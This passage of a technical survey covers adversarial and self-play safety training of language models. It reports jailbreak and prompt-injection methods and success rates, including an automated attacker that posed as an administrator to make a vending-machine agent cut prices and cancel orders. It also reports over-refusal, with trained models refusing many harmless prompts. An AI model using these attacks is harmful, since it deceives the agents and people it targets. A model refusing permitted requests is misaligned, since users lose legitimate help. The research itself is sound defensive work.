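The tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, not the collection used in training. GCG and PAIR are the searches described earlier. Best-of-N tries up to 1,000 random misspellings, rearrangements and changes of capitals. The direct attack sends the unmodified request 1,000 times, and inpainting uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of the five succeeded. The last row gives the share of prompts the model answered from XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble harmful ones. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.

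| Test | Original | Continuous attack only | MixAT | Diffusion prompts only | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 39 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| PAIR | 30 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Best-of-N | 99 | 0 | 2 | 88 | 0 |
| Direct | 33 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Inpainting | 98 | 88 | 77 | 23 | 32 |
| Any attack | 100 | 88 | 77 | 88 | 36 |
| Harmless prompts answered | 66.0 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 53.6 | 46.4 |

The two parts of DAT protect against different attacks. The continuous attack on recorded prompts nearly eliminates the success of best-of-N but hardly affects inpainting, while the diffusion prompts reduce the success of inpainting but hardly affect best-of-N. MixAT, an earlier defence that combines continuous attacks with searches such as GCG, remains almost as exposed to inpainting as continuous training alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT reduced the "any attack" rate to 18 per cent, compared with 75 for MixAT and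 93 for continuous training.

DAT's lead comes entirely from the inpainting row. On the other four attacks, Llama is about as robust after DAT as after continuous training. Inpainting uses the same kind of generator that produced DAT's training prompts, though for different requests. The experiment shows that training on samples from a generator protects against new samples from a similar generator, and that earlier defences gave almost no protection against them. It doesn't test the translations and changes of tense that motivated the work, so it doesn't show whether the diffusion model's effective support includes a prompt like D.

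#### More prompts and more effective prompts

Raising the number of diffusion prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting against Llama from 54 to 22 per cent, while the share of harmless prompts answered stayed near 40 per cent. The main comparison gave a success rate of 32 per cent with 16 prompts, so results evidently vary between set-ups. The number of prompts may matter because a larger sample is less likely to miss rare styles. A style with probability 0.001 has a 0.90 chance of being missed in 100 prompts and a 0.20 chance in 1,600, though the filter makes this only a rough guide.

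Hu and colleagues also compared the 16 best prompts per request with the 16 worst of the same 1,000. They tuned both defenders to answer the same number of harmless prompts. With the best prompts, the defender stopped inpainting on 78 per cent of requests, compared with 39 per cent with the worst. With only one good prompt per request, it stopped inpainting on 46 per cent, which is still more than with the 16 worst.

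They call the two groups high-likelihood and low-likelihood samples and conclude that training prompts have to come from the natural distribution of attacks. But the likelihood here is the probability the defender assigns to the harmful answer given the prompt. It measures how well a prompt works, not how likely a person is to write it. The result shows that the defender learns more from prompts that already break it than from prompts that don't, as a worst-case objective would predict. Testing whether it also learns more from natural prompts than from unnatural ones would require comparing prompts that are equally effective.

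### Learning one refusal

A defender can achieve low loss on varied prompts by learning a single answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD) sampled 100,000 answers from the released DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B to unmodified harmful requests. Of these, 99.66 per cent were identical, and there were only 268 distinct answers, compared with 99,699 from the original model. The DAT model also flatly refused 112 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, always with the same short sentence.

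The researchers tested whether DAT had made refusal in general more likely by scoring a fixed set of texts under the original and trained models. DAT raised the log-probability of its own standard refusal by 4.0 nats per token, but lowered that of differently worded refusals by 45.5 and that of compliant answers by 105.8.

The paper attributes this to the training loss, which is computed on one fixed refusal and one fixed harmful answer for each prompt. Two models can have the same loss on those texts but behave quite differently when an answer begins differently. When the researchers forced the DAT model to start with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared. Most of the continuations broke down into repetition or stopped, and a minority complied. The consequences are therefore less serious than the disappearance of refusals suggests, but the model had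 not learned to correct itself after a compliant start.

ASD trains on the model's own answers instead. The model under attack writes an answer, and a frozen copy supplies target probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. The copy sees only the plain request, without the attack, and would normally refuse it. If the attacked model has begun to comply, the copy's probabilities can steer it back towards a refusal in its own words. A similar comparison on harmless prompts limits other changes to the model.

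The paper tested both methods with one set of attacks. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Qwen, any attack | Llama, any attack | Qwen, harmless prompts answered | Llama, harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| DAT | 44 | 47 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| ASD | 14 | 8 | 31.2 | 44.0 |

DAT does worse here than in Hu and colleagues' own tests, mostly because PAIR succeeded on 35 per cent of requests on Qwen, compared with none in theirs. Implementations of the same attack evidently can differ greatly in strength. ASD also had an advantage, because its training pool included every kind of attack in the test, applied to different requests, except that the pool for Qwen had no direct requests. Its lead over DAT may therefore come as much from the wider choice of prompts as from the new way of training on answers. Two rounds of ASD applied to the DAT model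 reduced the "any attack" rate on Qwen to 1 per cent, and the resulting model answered 35.2 per cent of harmless prompts.

The refusals were more varied but no more accurate. Some of ASD's answers called a request to end a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands anyway. The ASD version of Qwen refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts that use an alarming word in another sense, compared with 20 per cent for DAT and 8 per cent for the original model.

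## How the set changes as both models train

In ordinary DRO, the ambiguity set stays the same throughout training, and only the worst distribution in it changes. An attacker that trains alongside the defender never exposes it to the whole set. In round $t$, the defender receives prompts from a single distribution $q_t$, which the attacker reached by training against recent versions of the defender.

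How far $q_t$ can travel depends on what the KL penalty measures. The attackers described so far pay for leaving a fixed reference generator $g$, so the ball they search stays where it is. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, instead penalise the attacker for leaving its own version from the previous round. With exact optimisation, and leaving aside their diversity bonus, each round tilts the previous result again:

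$$q_t(x)\propto q_{t-1}(x)\,e^{\ell_{t-1}(x)/\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q_T(x)\propto q_0(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell_t(x)\Big).$$

The centre of the ball now moves with the attacker, and only the support of $q_0$ limits the total drift. A prompt's weight now depends on its summed loss against all past defenders, so a prompt that earlier defenders failed on keeps some extra weight after the current defender has learned to refuse it. With a fixed centre, that extra weight disappears as soon as the current defender's loss on the prompt does.

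*CoDeL* (2026) compares fixed attackers with attackers that keep training. It tests them on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while using tools, such as an email or a web page. The success rate of a fixed suite of attacks fell from 40.4 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds, and the defender learned little from later rounds. The success rate of an attacker that kept training took ten rounds to fall from 29.4 to 3.2 per cent. The slower fall is consistent with continued pressure on the defender, but a changing attacker's success rate is hard to interpret because it also falls if the attacker gets worse.

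### Cycling and forgetting

Suppose a defender has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1. Its loss on the role-play prompt B is $(1-w)^2$ and its loss on the translation D is $w^2$, so any change in $w$ that lowers one loss raises the other. If the attacker writes only B, training moves $w$ to 1, and the defender always complies with D. When the attacker switches to D, training moves $w$ to 0, and the defender complies with B again.

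This cycle can continue forever. Every round ends with zero loss on the latest attacker's prompts and a loss of 1 on the other prompt. Training on an equal mixture of B and D would settle at $w=\tfrac12$, with a loss of 0.25 on each, the lowest worst-case loss this defender can reach.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting by taking the attacks that succeeded at time $t_0$ and averaging the change in their success rates by a later time $t$. If this average exceeds a tolerance, the defender counts as having forgotten. This definition misses the cycle above. D's success rate is 1 when the attacker finds it, 0 after the repair, and 1 again after the next switch, so the change since discovery is zero. Comparing the current success rate with the lowest one since discovery would detect the relapse.

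The attacker and defender can cycle even though Zheng and colleagues prove that their game approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. The proof applies to the average of all $T$ attackers and the average of all $T$ defenders, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, but the practical algorithm returns the last pair. In the example, the average defender complies with each prompt half the time, whereas the last defender always complies with one of them. The proof also assumes exact optimisation in every round and an attacker that starts with equal probability on every prompt.

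### Replaying prompts and storing attackers

The usual remedy is to mix old attacks into the training data. If a share $\rho$ of the prompts comes from earlier attackers, with weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the defender trains on

$$m_t=(1-\rho)\,q_t+\rho\sum_{i<t}w_i\,q_i.$$

Since losses are never negative, an expected loss of $L$ under this mixture implies a loss of at most $L/(\rho w_i)$ under attacker $i$. If ten earlier attackers share half of the data equally, each has a weight of 0.05, so a mixture loss of 0.02 guarantees only that the loss against any one of them is at most 0.4. A worst-case objective would instead shift weight towards the attackers that still succeed. Its ambiguity set would contain every mixture of the stored attackers, and would keep growing if none were deleted. P-DRO used its stored adversaries in a similar way, but only to choose among saved models.

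Storing prompts gives a smaller set than storing attackers, because a pool of old prompts can only be reweighted. *COPA* (2026) selects old attacks with a softmax that favours those on which the defender only weakly prefers the safe response, which amounts to exponential tilting of the pool. It keeps a separate buffer for each type of attack so that one type can't displace the others.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays failures using a priority rule that favours items with low rewards and few past replays. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate over six kinds of attack was 77.7 per cent with no defence, 5.1 per cent after joint training without replay, 4.2 per cent with replay but no priority rule, and 2.0 per cent with both. Joint training alone produced most of the improvement, but adding prioritised replay more than halved the remaining success rate.

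Pools have limited room, and the rules for deleting prompts can reintroduce forgetting. Wang and colleagues remove a prompt once the defender handles it well enough. Yu and colleagues count each attack's successes and refusals, shrink both counts by a tenth every round so that older results count less, and delete an attack when its estimated threat is low. At their default settings, they delete an attack if the defender refuses it in the two rounds after its discovery. The defender then trains on that prompt again only if the attacker rediscovers it.

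Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, store whole models of both roles. Old attackers remind the defender of earlier attacks, and old defenders give the attacker more varied opponents. They tested the method on prompt injection, counting a case as safely completed if the defender finished the user's task and the attack failed. In a single-run comparison, the shares were as follows:

| Stored opponents | Tasks completed safely (%) |
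|---|---|
| None | 51.7 |
| For the defender only | 52.2 |
| For the attacker only | 52.7 |
| For both | 54.1 |

These differences are small. The defender improved far more when it was afterwards fine-tuned on successful demonstrations by stronger models, collected while the stored attackers tried to disrupt those models. This raised safe completion from 54.8 to 76.2 per cent and cut attack success from 25.8 to 0.2 per cent.

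### Self-RedTeam's guarantee for every prompt

Liu and colleagues call their system Self-RedTeam. They prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof needs four premises:

- An unsafe response earns −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1. The defender maximises this reward and the attacker minimises it.
- Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.
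- The attacker can choose any strategy, including one that always sends the same prompt.
- The defender can refuse everything, and a refusal never earns less than 0.

Suppose the equilibrium defender always answers some prompt $x_0$ unsafely. An attacker that sent only $x_0$ would keep the reward at −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium reward is also −1. But the defender could raise it to 0 or more by refusing everything, which contradicts the second premise. This argument requires only that the attacker be able to send $x_0$, even if it never does.

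Because language models sample their answers, the argument bounds only the expected reward on each prompt. If safe answers to $x_0$ earn 1, a defender that answers it unsafely half the time has an expected reward of 0, which satisfies the bound.

A KL penalty weakens the guarantee because it puts a price on always sending $x_0$. If the attacker minimises the reward plus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g)$, that strategy costs $\tau\ln(1/g(x_0))$, and the same argument gives only

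$$\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)]\;\ge\;-\tau\ln\frac{1}{g(x_0)}.$$

The reward can't fall below −1, so this bound is informative only if $g(x_0)$ exceeds $e^{-1/\tau}$. At $\tau=0.2$ the threshold is about 0.007, so the bound doesn't protect a prompt that the reference generator writes once in a trillion attempts. Liu and colleagues use a coefficient of 0.01, which lowers the threshold to about $4\times10^{-44}$. Many short prompts are more probable than that, but long ones can easily be less probable.

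An attacker network with limited flexibility leaves a similar gap. If no setting of its parameters makes it send $x_0$ reliably, equilibrium does not guarantee that the defender responds safely to $x_0$. The definition of equilibrium also assumes that each side can change alone, but in Self-RedTeam neither can, because both roles share one set of parameters.

Liu and colleagues limit each side to strategies that follow validity rules, and argue that the theorem then holds against every valid attacker. But their own examples of such rules exclude both of the strategies that the proof relies on. A valid attacker must remain capable of writing harmless prompts, so it can't always send a harmful $x_0$, and a valid defender can't refuse everything because it must not refuse harmless prompts. Suppose half of the attacker's prompts must be harmless and the defender earns 1 on each of those. The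 defender could then fail on $x_0$ every time and still average 0. The theorem still bounds the average reward against each valid attacker, provided that some valid defender can achieve a non-negative average.

### MAGIC's guarantee for every prompt

Wen and colleagues use a stronger equilibrium in MAGIC. Because the defender sees the prompt before it answers, they require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best available answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker doesn't send. They define an answer as safe if its reward is at least 0, and assume that every prompt has a safe fallback answer.

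A best response puts probability only on answers with the highest available reward. The fallback earns at least 0, so every answer the defender might give also earns at least 0 and is therefore safe. This conclusion applies to each possible answer, not just their average, so it holds even when the defender randomizes.

The theorem assumes that the defender responds optimally to every prompt, so it would hold with a weak attacker or with none. Training pushes the defender towards optimal responses only on the prompts it sees. On other prompts, the quality of its responses depends on how well what it has learned carries over.

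In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on, then made less progress as the defenders adapted. They interpret this as the game approaching an equilibrium, but an attacker stuck on a few strategies would produce the same plateau. Yu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAGIC, write that this kind of training tends to end in local optima, where the attacker has collapsed to a few strategies and the defender has forgotten earlier attacks.

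### When the attacker's distribution doesn't matter

MAGIC's proof points to a more general fact. Suppose the defender could choose its response to each prompt independently. Its objective would be

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_x q(x)\,\ell\big(x,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

and each term could be minimised separately. The probability $q(x)$ multiplies a term without changing where its minimum lies. Any two distributions that give positive probability to the same prompts would therefore produce the same optimal responses, however differently they weighted them. A KL penalty on the defender, averaged over the same prompts, doesn't change this, because $q(x)$ multiplies the penalty too.

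The choice of ambiguity set then matters for three reasons. First, the defender uses the same parameters for every prompt. The defender with the single parameter $w$ can't improve on B without getting worse on D, so the compromise depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Sharing parameters can also help, since what the defender learns from one role-play prompt may carry over to others. Second, data is finite, so the defender learns only from prompts in the attacker's effective support. Third, some prompts have zero probability, as D does under $p$.

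The argument also assumes that the loss depends only on the prompt and the response. In both MAGIC and AdvGame, the reward also depends on the hidden seed. If a harmful and a harmless seed could be rewritten into the same prompt, the best response would depend on which seed was the more likely source, and that likelihood depends on the attacker.

For a large language model, shared parameters and unvisited prompts seem to matter most. More varied attacks help with both, while putting more weight on attacks the defender already sees helps only with the compromise caused by shared parameters.

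### Regret in place of loss

A loss-maximising attacker can waste training on prompts that no defender could handle. Suppose a rewrite is so ambiguous that every possible answer has an expected loss of 0.5. The attacker would choose it over B, whose loss is 0.30, even though the defender can improve only on B.

Regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the loss. If $\ell^*(x)$ is the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on $x$, the objective becomes

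$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\ell_\theta(x)-\ell^*(x)\big].$$

The ambiguous prompt now has a regret of 0 and B keeps a regret of 0.30, assuming that some model always refuses it.

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to ordinary helpfulness training with a method called eva. One player, the creator, supplies prompts and the other, the solver, answers them. Nobody knows the best achievable reward, so eva samples several answers to each prompt and takes the difference between the best reward and either the average or the worst. It selects prompts in proportion to this difference, has a language model write variations on them, and trains the solver on the results. One version also keeps a buffer of generated prompts and mixes them with the original ones.

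Training Gemma-2-9B this way raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 51.6 to 60.1 per cent with DPO and from 52.6 to 62.4 per cent with an online method. The online results were comparable to ordinary training on six times as many human-written prompts.

The substitute for regret would be riskier in safety training. If the defender complies with D in every sampled answer, the best answer is no better than the average, so the estimated regret is zero. The true regret is 1, because the defender could have refused. For C, which the defender refuses one time in ten, eight samples would include at least one refusal only 57 per cent of the time. The estimate could therefore fail to distinguish the prompts that most need repair from those that no defender can handle.

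Regret also can't replace a check on whether the prompts are valid. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model write short Python programs and predict their output. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent to between 67 and 71 per cent under every reward they tried. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 per cent under every reward, even one based on the true output. In a red-team game a fallible judge has to do the filtering, and it may not be obvious at first that the judge is letting invalid prompts through. When Pu and colleagues let through 5 per cent of the failing programs, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on validation tasks barely moved.

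### What joint training achieved in Self-RedTeam and MAGIC

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites only half of the training prompts, drawn equally from harmful and harmless seeds. The other half are unaltered seeds in the same proportions, so the defender keeps training on plain requests whatever the attacker does.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, in per cent, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. "Ordinary answers" means training also included the model's own normal responses.

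| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 9.4 | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 5.4 | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts, ordinary answers | 12.2 | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, ordinary answers | 8.0 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 38.1 |

Self-play helped most on WildJailbreak, whose disguised requests resemble the attacker's rewrites. The ordinary answers restored helpfulness but reduced safety somewhat, and they removed self-play's advantage on DAN.

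The version with ordinary answers also halved the success rate of PAIR, from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several turns, only from 76 to 66 per cent. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes a single message, so its set does not include multi-turn conversations.

The moving defender kept the attacker more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, out of the 35 in the classification. That is a clear improvement, but it still leaves most of the known tactics rare or absent. (AdvGRPO's attacker also trained against a moving defender and still converged on a few framings.)

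MAGIC's comparison is less favourable to joint training. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wen and colleagues report these percentages:

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 |
| Both models in turns | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |

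The defender trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the one trained against an attacker that kept training, but the jointly trained defender refused fewer harmless requests.

MAGIC's attacker began with examples of 20 rewriting strategies and learned during training to combine them, for instance by wrapping a request in a role-play and then translating it into French. Joint training can therefore produce prompts that don't closely resemble any of the starting examples, provided the attacker already has the strategies to combine.

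### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes joint training at OpenAI on a far larger scale. The attacker began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The paper describes it as the largest documented safety training run.

Most of the work concerns prompt injection. The attacker may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. An attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward. For jailbreaks, further filters reject conversations that no plausible user would write and attacks that already contain the harmful material and need only a translation or similar change. These rules define the set, and the attacker exploits gaps in them. In one experiment, the defender had instructions never to output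 Unicode symbols, so the attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a failure.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others. Because the attacker can query its opponent, it can learn a separate prompt distribution for each defender.

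Their experiments show little sign of cycling on the attacker's side. On a task where system instructions conflict with user messages, later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, old or new. Training against a learning attacker also made defenders more robust, and did so faster, than training against a frozen one, even one that could refine its attacks by querying the defender.

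GPT-Red also worked outside its training environments. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, it broke GPT-5.1 more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5 did. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

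OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked a collection of attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with access to files and tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out category, and 89 per cent in the best one. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded.

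The largest improvement was on injected text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent. But the two models differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, which supplied both the training attacks and this test. The competition's human-written attacks are a more independent check. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though one attack that appeared to succeed had been graded wrongly. However, people wrote those attacks against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks, so the evidence is strongest for text injections.

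## Radius and temperature: average loss against worst-case loss

A developer who trains on a KL ball must choose how far to move from average loss towards worst-case loss. The developer can set a radius $\kappa$, which limits the divergence, or a temperature $\tau$, which sets the penalty on it. For a fixed defender, each radius has an equivalent temperature, but that equivalence shifts as training changes the defender.

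### From radius to temperature and back

At temperature $\tau$ the worst distribution is the tilted distribution $q_\tau$, and its divergence from $p$ is the radius that $\tau$ implies. *RAD-TFM* (2026) proves that this divergence falls strictly as the temperature rises, so each radius between its two limits corresponds to exactly one temperature. The divergence approaches zero at high temperatures and $-\ln P_{\max}$ at low temperatures, where $P_{\max}$ is the probability that $p$ gives to the prompts with the highest loss. In the four-prompt example the upper limit is 4.61 nats.

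The temperature is also the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the radius. At $\tau=0.2$, increasing the radius by 0.01 nats raises the worst-case loss by about 0.002. The slope falls as the radius grows, so each extra nat adds less.

Suppose training cuts the defender's loss on C from 0.90 to 0.30 and doesn't change its losses on A and B. The table compares holding the temperature fixed with holding the radius fixed.

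| Situation | τ | κ | A | B | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.402 |
| After, same temperature | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.120 |
| After, same radius | 0.079 | 1.11 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.231 |

At a fixed temperature, the implied radius shrinks from 1.11 to 0.13 nats. Keeping the radius at 1.11 nats requires lowering the temperature to 0.079, which puts most of the weight on B.

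The same thing happens when the defender improves evenly. Halving every loss at a fixed temperature has the same effect on the weights as doubling the temperature, and in the example it shrinks the radius from 1.11 to 0.10. At a fixed radius the weights don't change, because the matching temperature halves along with the losses. So as the defender gets better, training at a fixed temperature drifts back towards average-loss training, while training at a fixed radius keeps weighting the highest losses just as heavily, even when the remaining differences between losses are mostly noise.

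A red-team attacker with a fixed KL coefficient is in the first situation. With the reference generator from the earlier example and $\tau=0.2$, the optimal attacker is 1.30 nats from its reference. If the defender learns to treat D as safely as A, that distance falls to 0.19 nats, even though the coefficient hasn't changed.

Methods differ in whether they fix the radius or the temperature. Jin and colleagues fix the radius and recompute the temperature for every minibatch. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a KL ball for each prompt, convert its radius to a temperature, and fix that temperature during the update. They then drop the term $\tau\kappa$ from the dual because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters. This doesn't change the gradient, but the radius no longer constrains anything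 during the update.

### The small-radius rule

For small radii there is a shortcut that needs only the mean and standard deviation of the loss. Write $b=1/\tau$ and $\psi(b)=\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{b\ell}]$. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, uses two equations that link the radius, the temperature and the worst-case loss:

$$\kappa=b\,\psi'(b)-\psi(b),\qquad \max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\psi'(b).$$

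Let $\bar\ell$, $\sigma^2$ and $m_3$ be the mean, variance and third central moment of the loss under $p$. Expanding $\psi$ around $b=0$ gives

$$\kappa=\tfrac12\sigma^2b^2+\tfrac13m_3b^3+\dots,\qquad \psi'(b)=\bar\ell+\sigma^2b+\tfrac12m_3b^2+\dots$$

To leading order the first equation gives $b=\sqrt{2\kappa}/\sigma$, so the temperature is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2\kappa}$. Substituting this into the second equation, and keeping one more term, gives

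$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]\approx\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\sigma+\frac{m_3}{3\sigma^2}\,\kappa.$$

The first two terms are the small-radius rule, the mean plus $\sqrt{2\kappa}$ standard deviations. This is the KL case of the earlier expansion for smooth $f$. In the four-prompt example, where the standard deviation is 0.109, the rule gave 0.095 at $\tau=1$ (a radius of about 0.009). The exact value is 0.097, and the third term accounts for the difference.

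That term is positive when most losses are low and a few are very high, which is the usual pattern for a model with some safety training. The rule then understates the worst case, by a large amount at wide radii. At $\kappa=1.11$ it gives 0.24, while the exact value is 0.40. Adding the third term raises the estimate to 0.44, which is slightly too high.

The rule also helps compare radii across divergences. Jin and colleagues set a radius of 0.01 for their KL ball and 0.1 for their chi-square ball. The KL ball adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the mean loss. The chi-square formula is the mean plus $\sqrt\kappa$ standard deviations, so that ball adds up to 0.32. The two versions therefore differ in strength as well as shape, which complicates any comparison of their scores.

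*Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) gives a reason to solve the robust problem instead of adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the loss. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the robust problem is also convex, while the standard-deviation version can have many local minima. This advantage doesn't apply to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

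### WARDEN: a KL ball over adversarial examples

The fullest test of these settings on language-model safety comes from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, which names its method WARDEN. WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged and alters only how training combines the losses on the attacked prompts. For each minibatch it minimises

$$\lambda\kappa+(\lambda+\tau_0)\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/(\lambda+\tau_0)}\big],$$

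where $\tau_0$ is a small fixed penalty and $\lambda\ge0$ is the dual variable, the part of the temperature that enforces the radius. The effective temperature is $\lambda+\tau_0$, so it can't fall below $\tau_0$. If the radius doesn't bind on some minibatch, $\lambda$ is zero and the fixed penalty alone sets the weights. Since each minibatch has its own ball, a batch of easy examples still counts as much as a batch of hard ones.

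The researchers tried two ways of setting $\lambda$. The "learned" version treats $\lambda$ as one more parameter and updates it by gradient descent from a starting value of 5. The "recomputed" version finds the best value for every minibatch by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the solution.

The experiments added WARDEN to three existing methods. CAT attacks the prompts' embeddings and trains on ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. CAPO uses similar attacks with a preference loss and no ordinary conversations. MixAT combines embedding attacks with attacks in real text. The tests used direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated searches, GCG and AutoDAN. The table gives, in per cent, the average success rate of these four attacks and the share of simple harmless questions the model answered. "Base" is the same method without WARDEN.

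| Model and method | Attacks, base | Attacks, learned | Attacks, recomputed | Harmless, base | Harmless, learned | Harmless, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
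| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where recomputing $\lambda$ more than halved the attack success rate but also eliminated one harmless answer in forty. The researchers conclude that WARDEN helps most when the original method leaves many failures, and the table broadly supports this conclusion.

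Two rows look much worse once the harmless questions are counted. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, the model went from answering 39 of 40 harmless questions to answering 22 with the learned version and 19 with the recomputed one. Some of the fall in attack success there must be suspect, since a model that refuses about half of all simple questions will refuse many attacks too. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, the learned version stopped every attack but answered only 26 of 40 harmless questions, despite the ordinary conversations CAT trains on.

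Most of the smaller differences can't be interpreted because the test set had only 40 harmful requests. One more success for GCG would add 2.5 percentage points to its success rate and 0.6 to the average. Even zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7 per cent. Retraining also changed the results. The published CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an average attack success rate of 1.3 per cent, while the researchers' own CAT run, which they used as the baseline, had 6.3 per cent. That gap is larger than the one between their run and the recomputed WARDEN version.

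#### How the radius and the dual variable mattered

The researchers varied the radius in one setting, Mistral-7B with CAPO and a recomputed $\lambda$. Attack success fell as the radius grew to about 0.1 nats, then rose. General abilities barely changed over the range.

This doesn't make 0.1 a good default. The selected radii for the other combinations run from 0.05 to 0.8. With CAPO and a recomputed $\lambda$, all three models used a radius of 0.1, but the resulting defenders answered 47.5, 95 and 97.5 per cent of the harmless questions. That radius was evidently far too aggressive for one model and fine for the other two, unless the slightly lower $\tau_0$ on Zephyr explains the difference.

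On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was 53.6 per cent with $\lambda$ fixed at 5, 36.9 per cent when $\lambda$ was learned from a starting value of 5, and 20.6 per cent when it was recomputed. The fixed version did worse than CAPO without reweighting, which had 44.1 per cent. A high temperature should behave much like plain averaging, so variation between runs may explain part of that gap.

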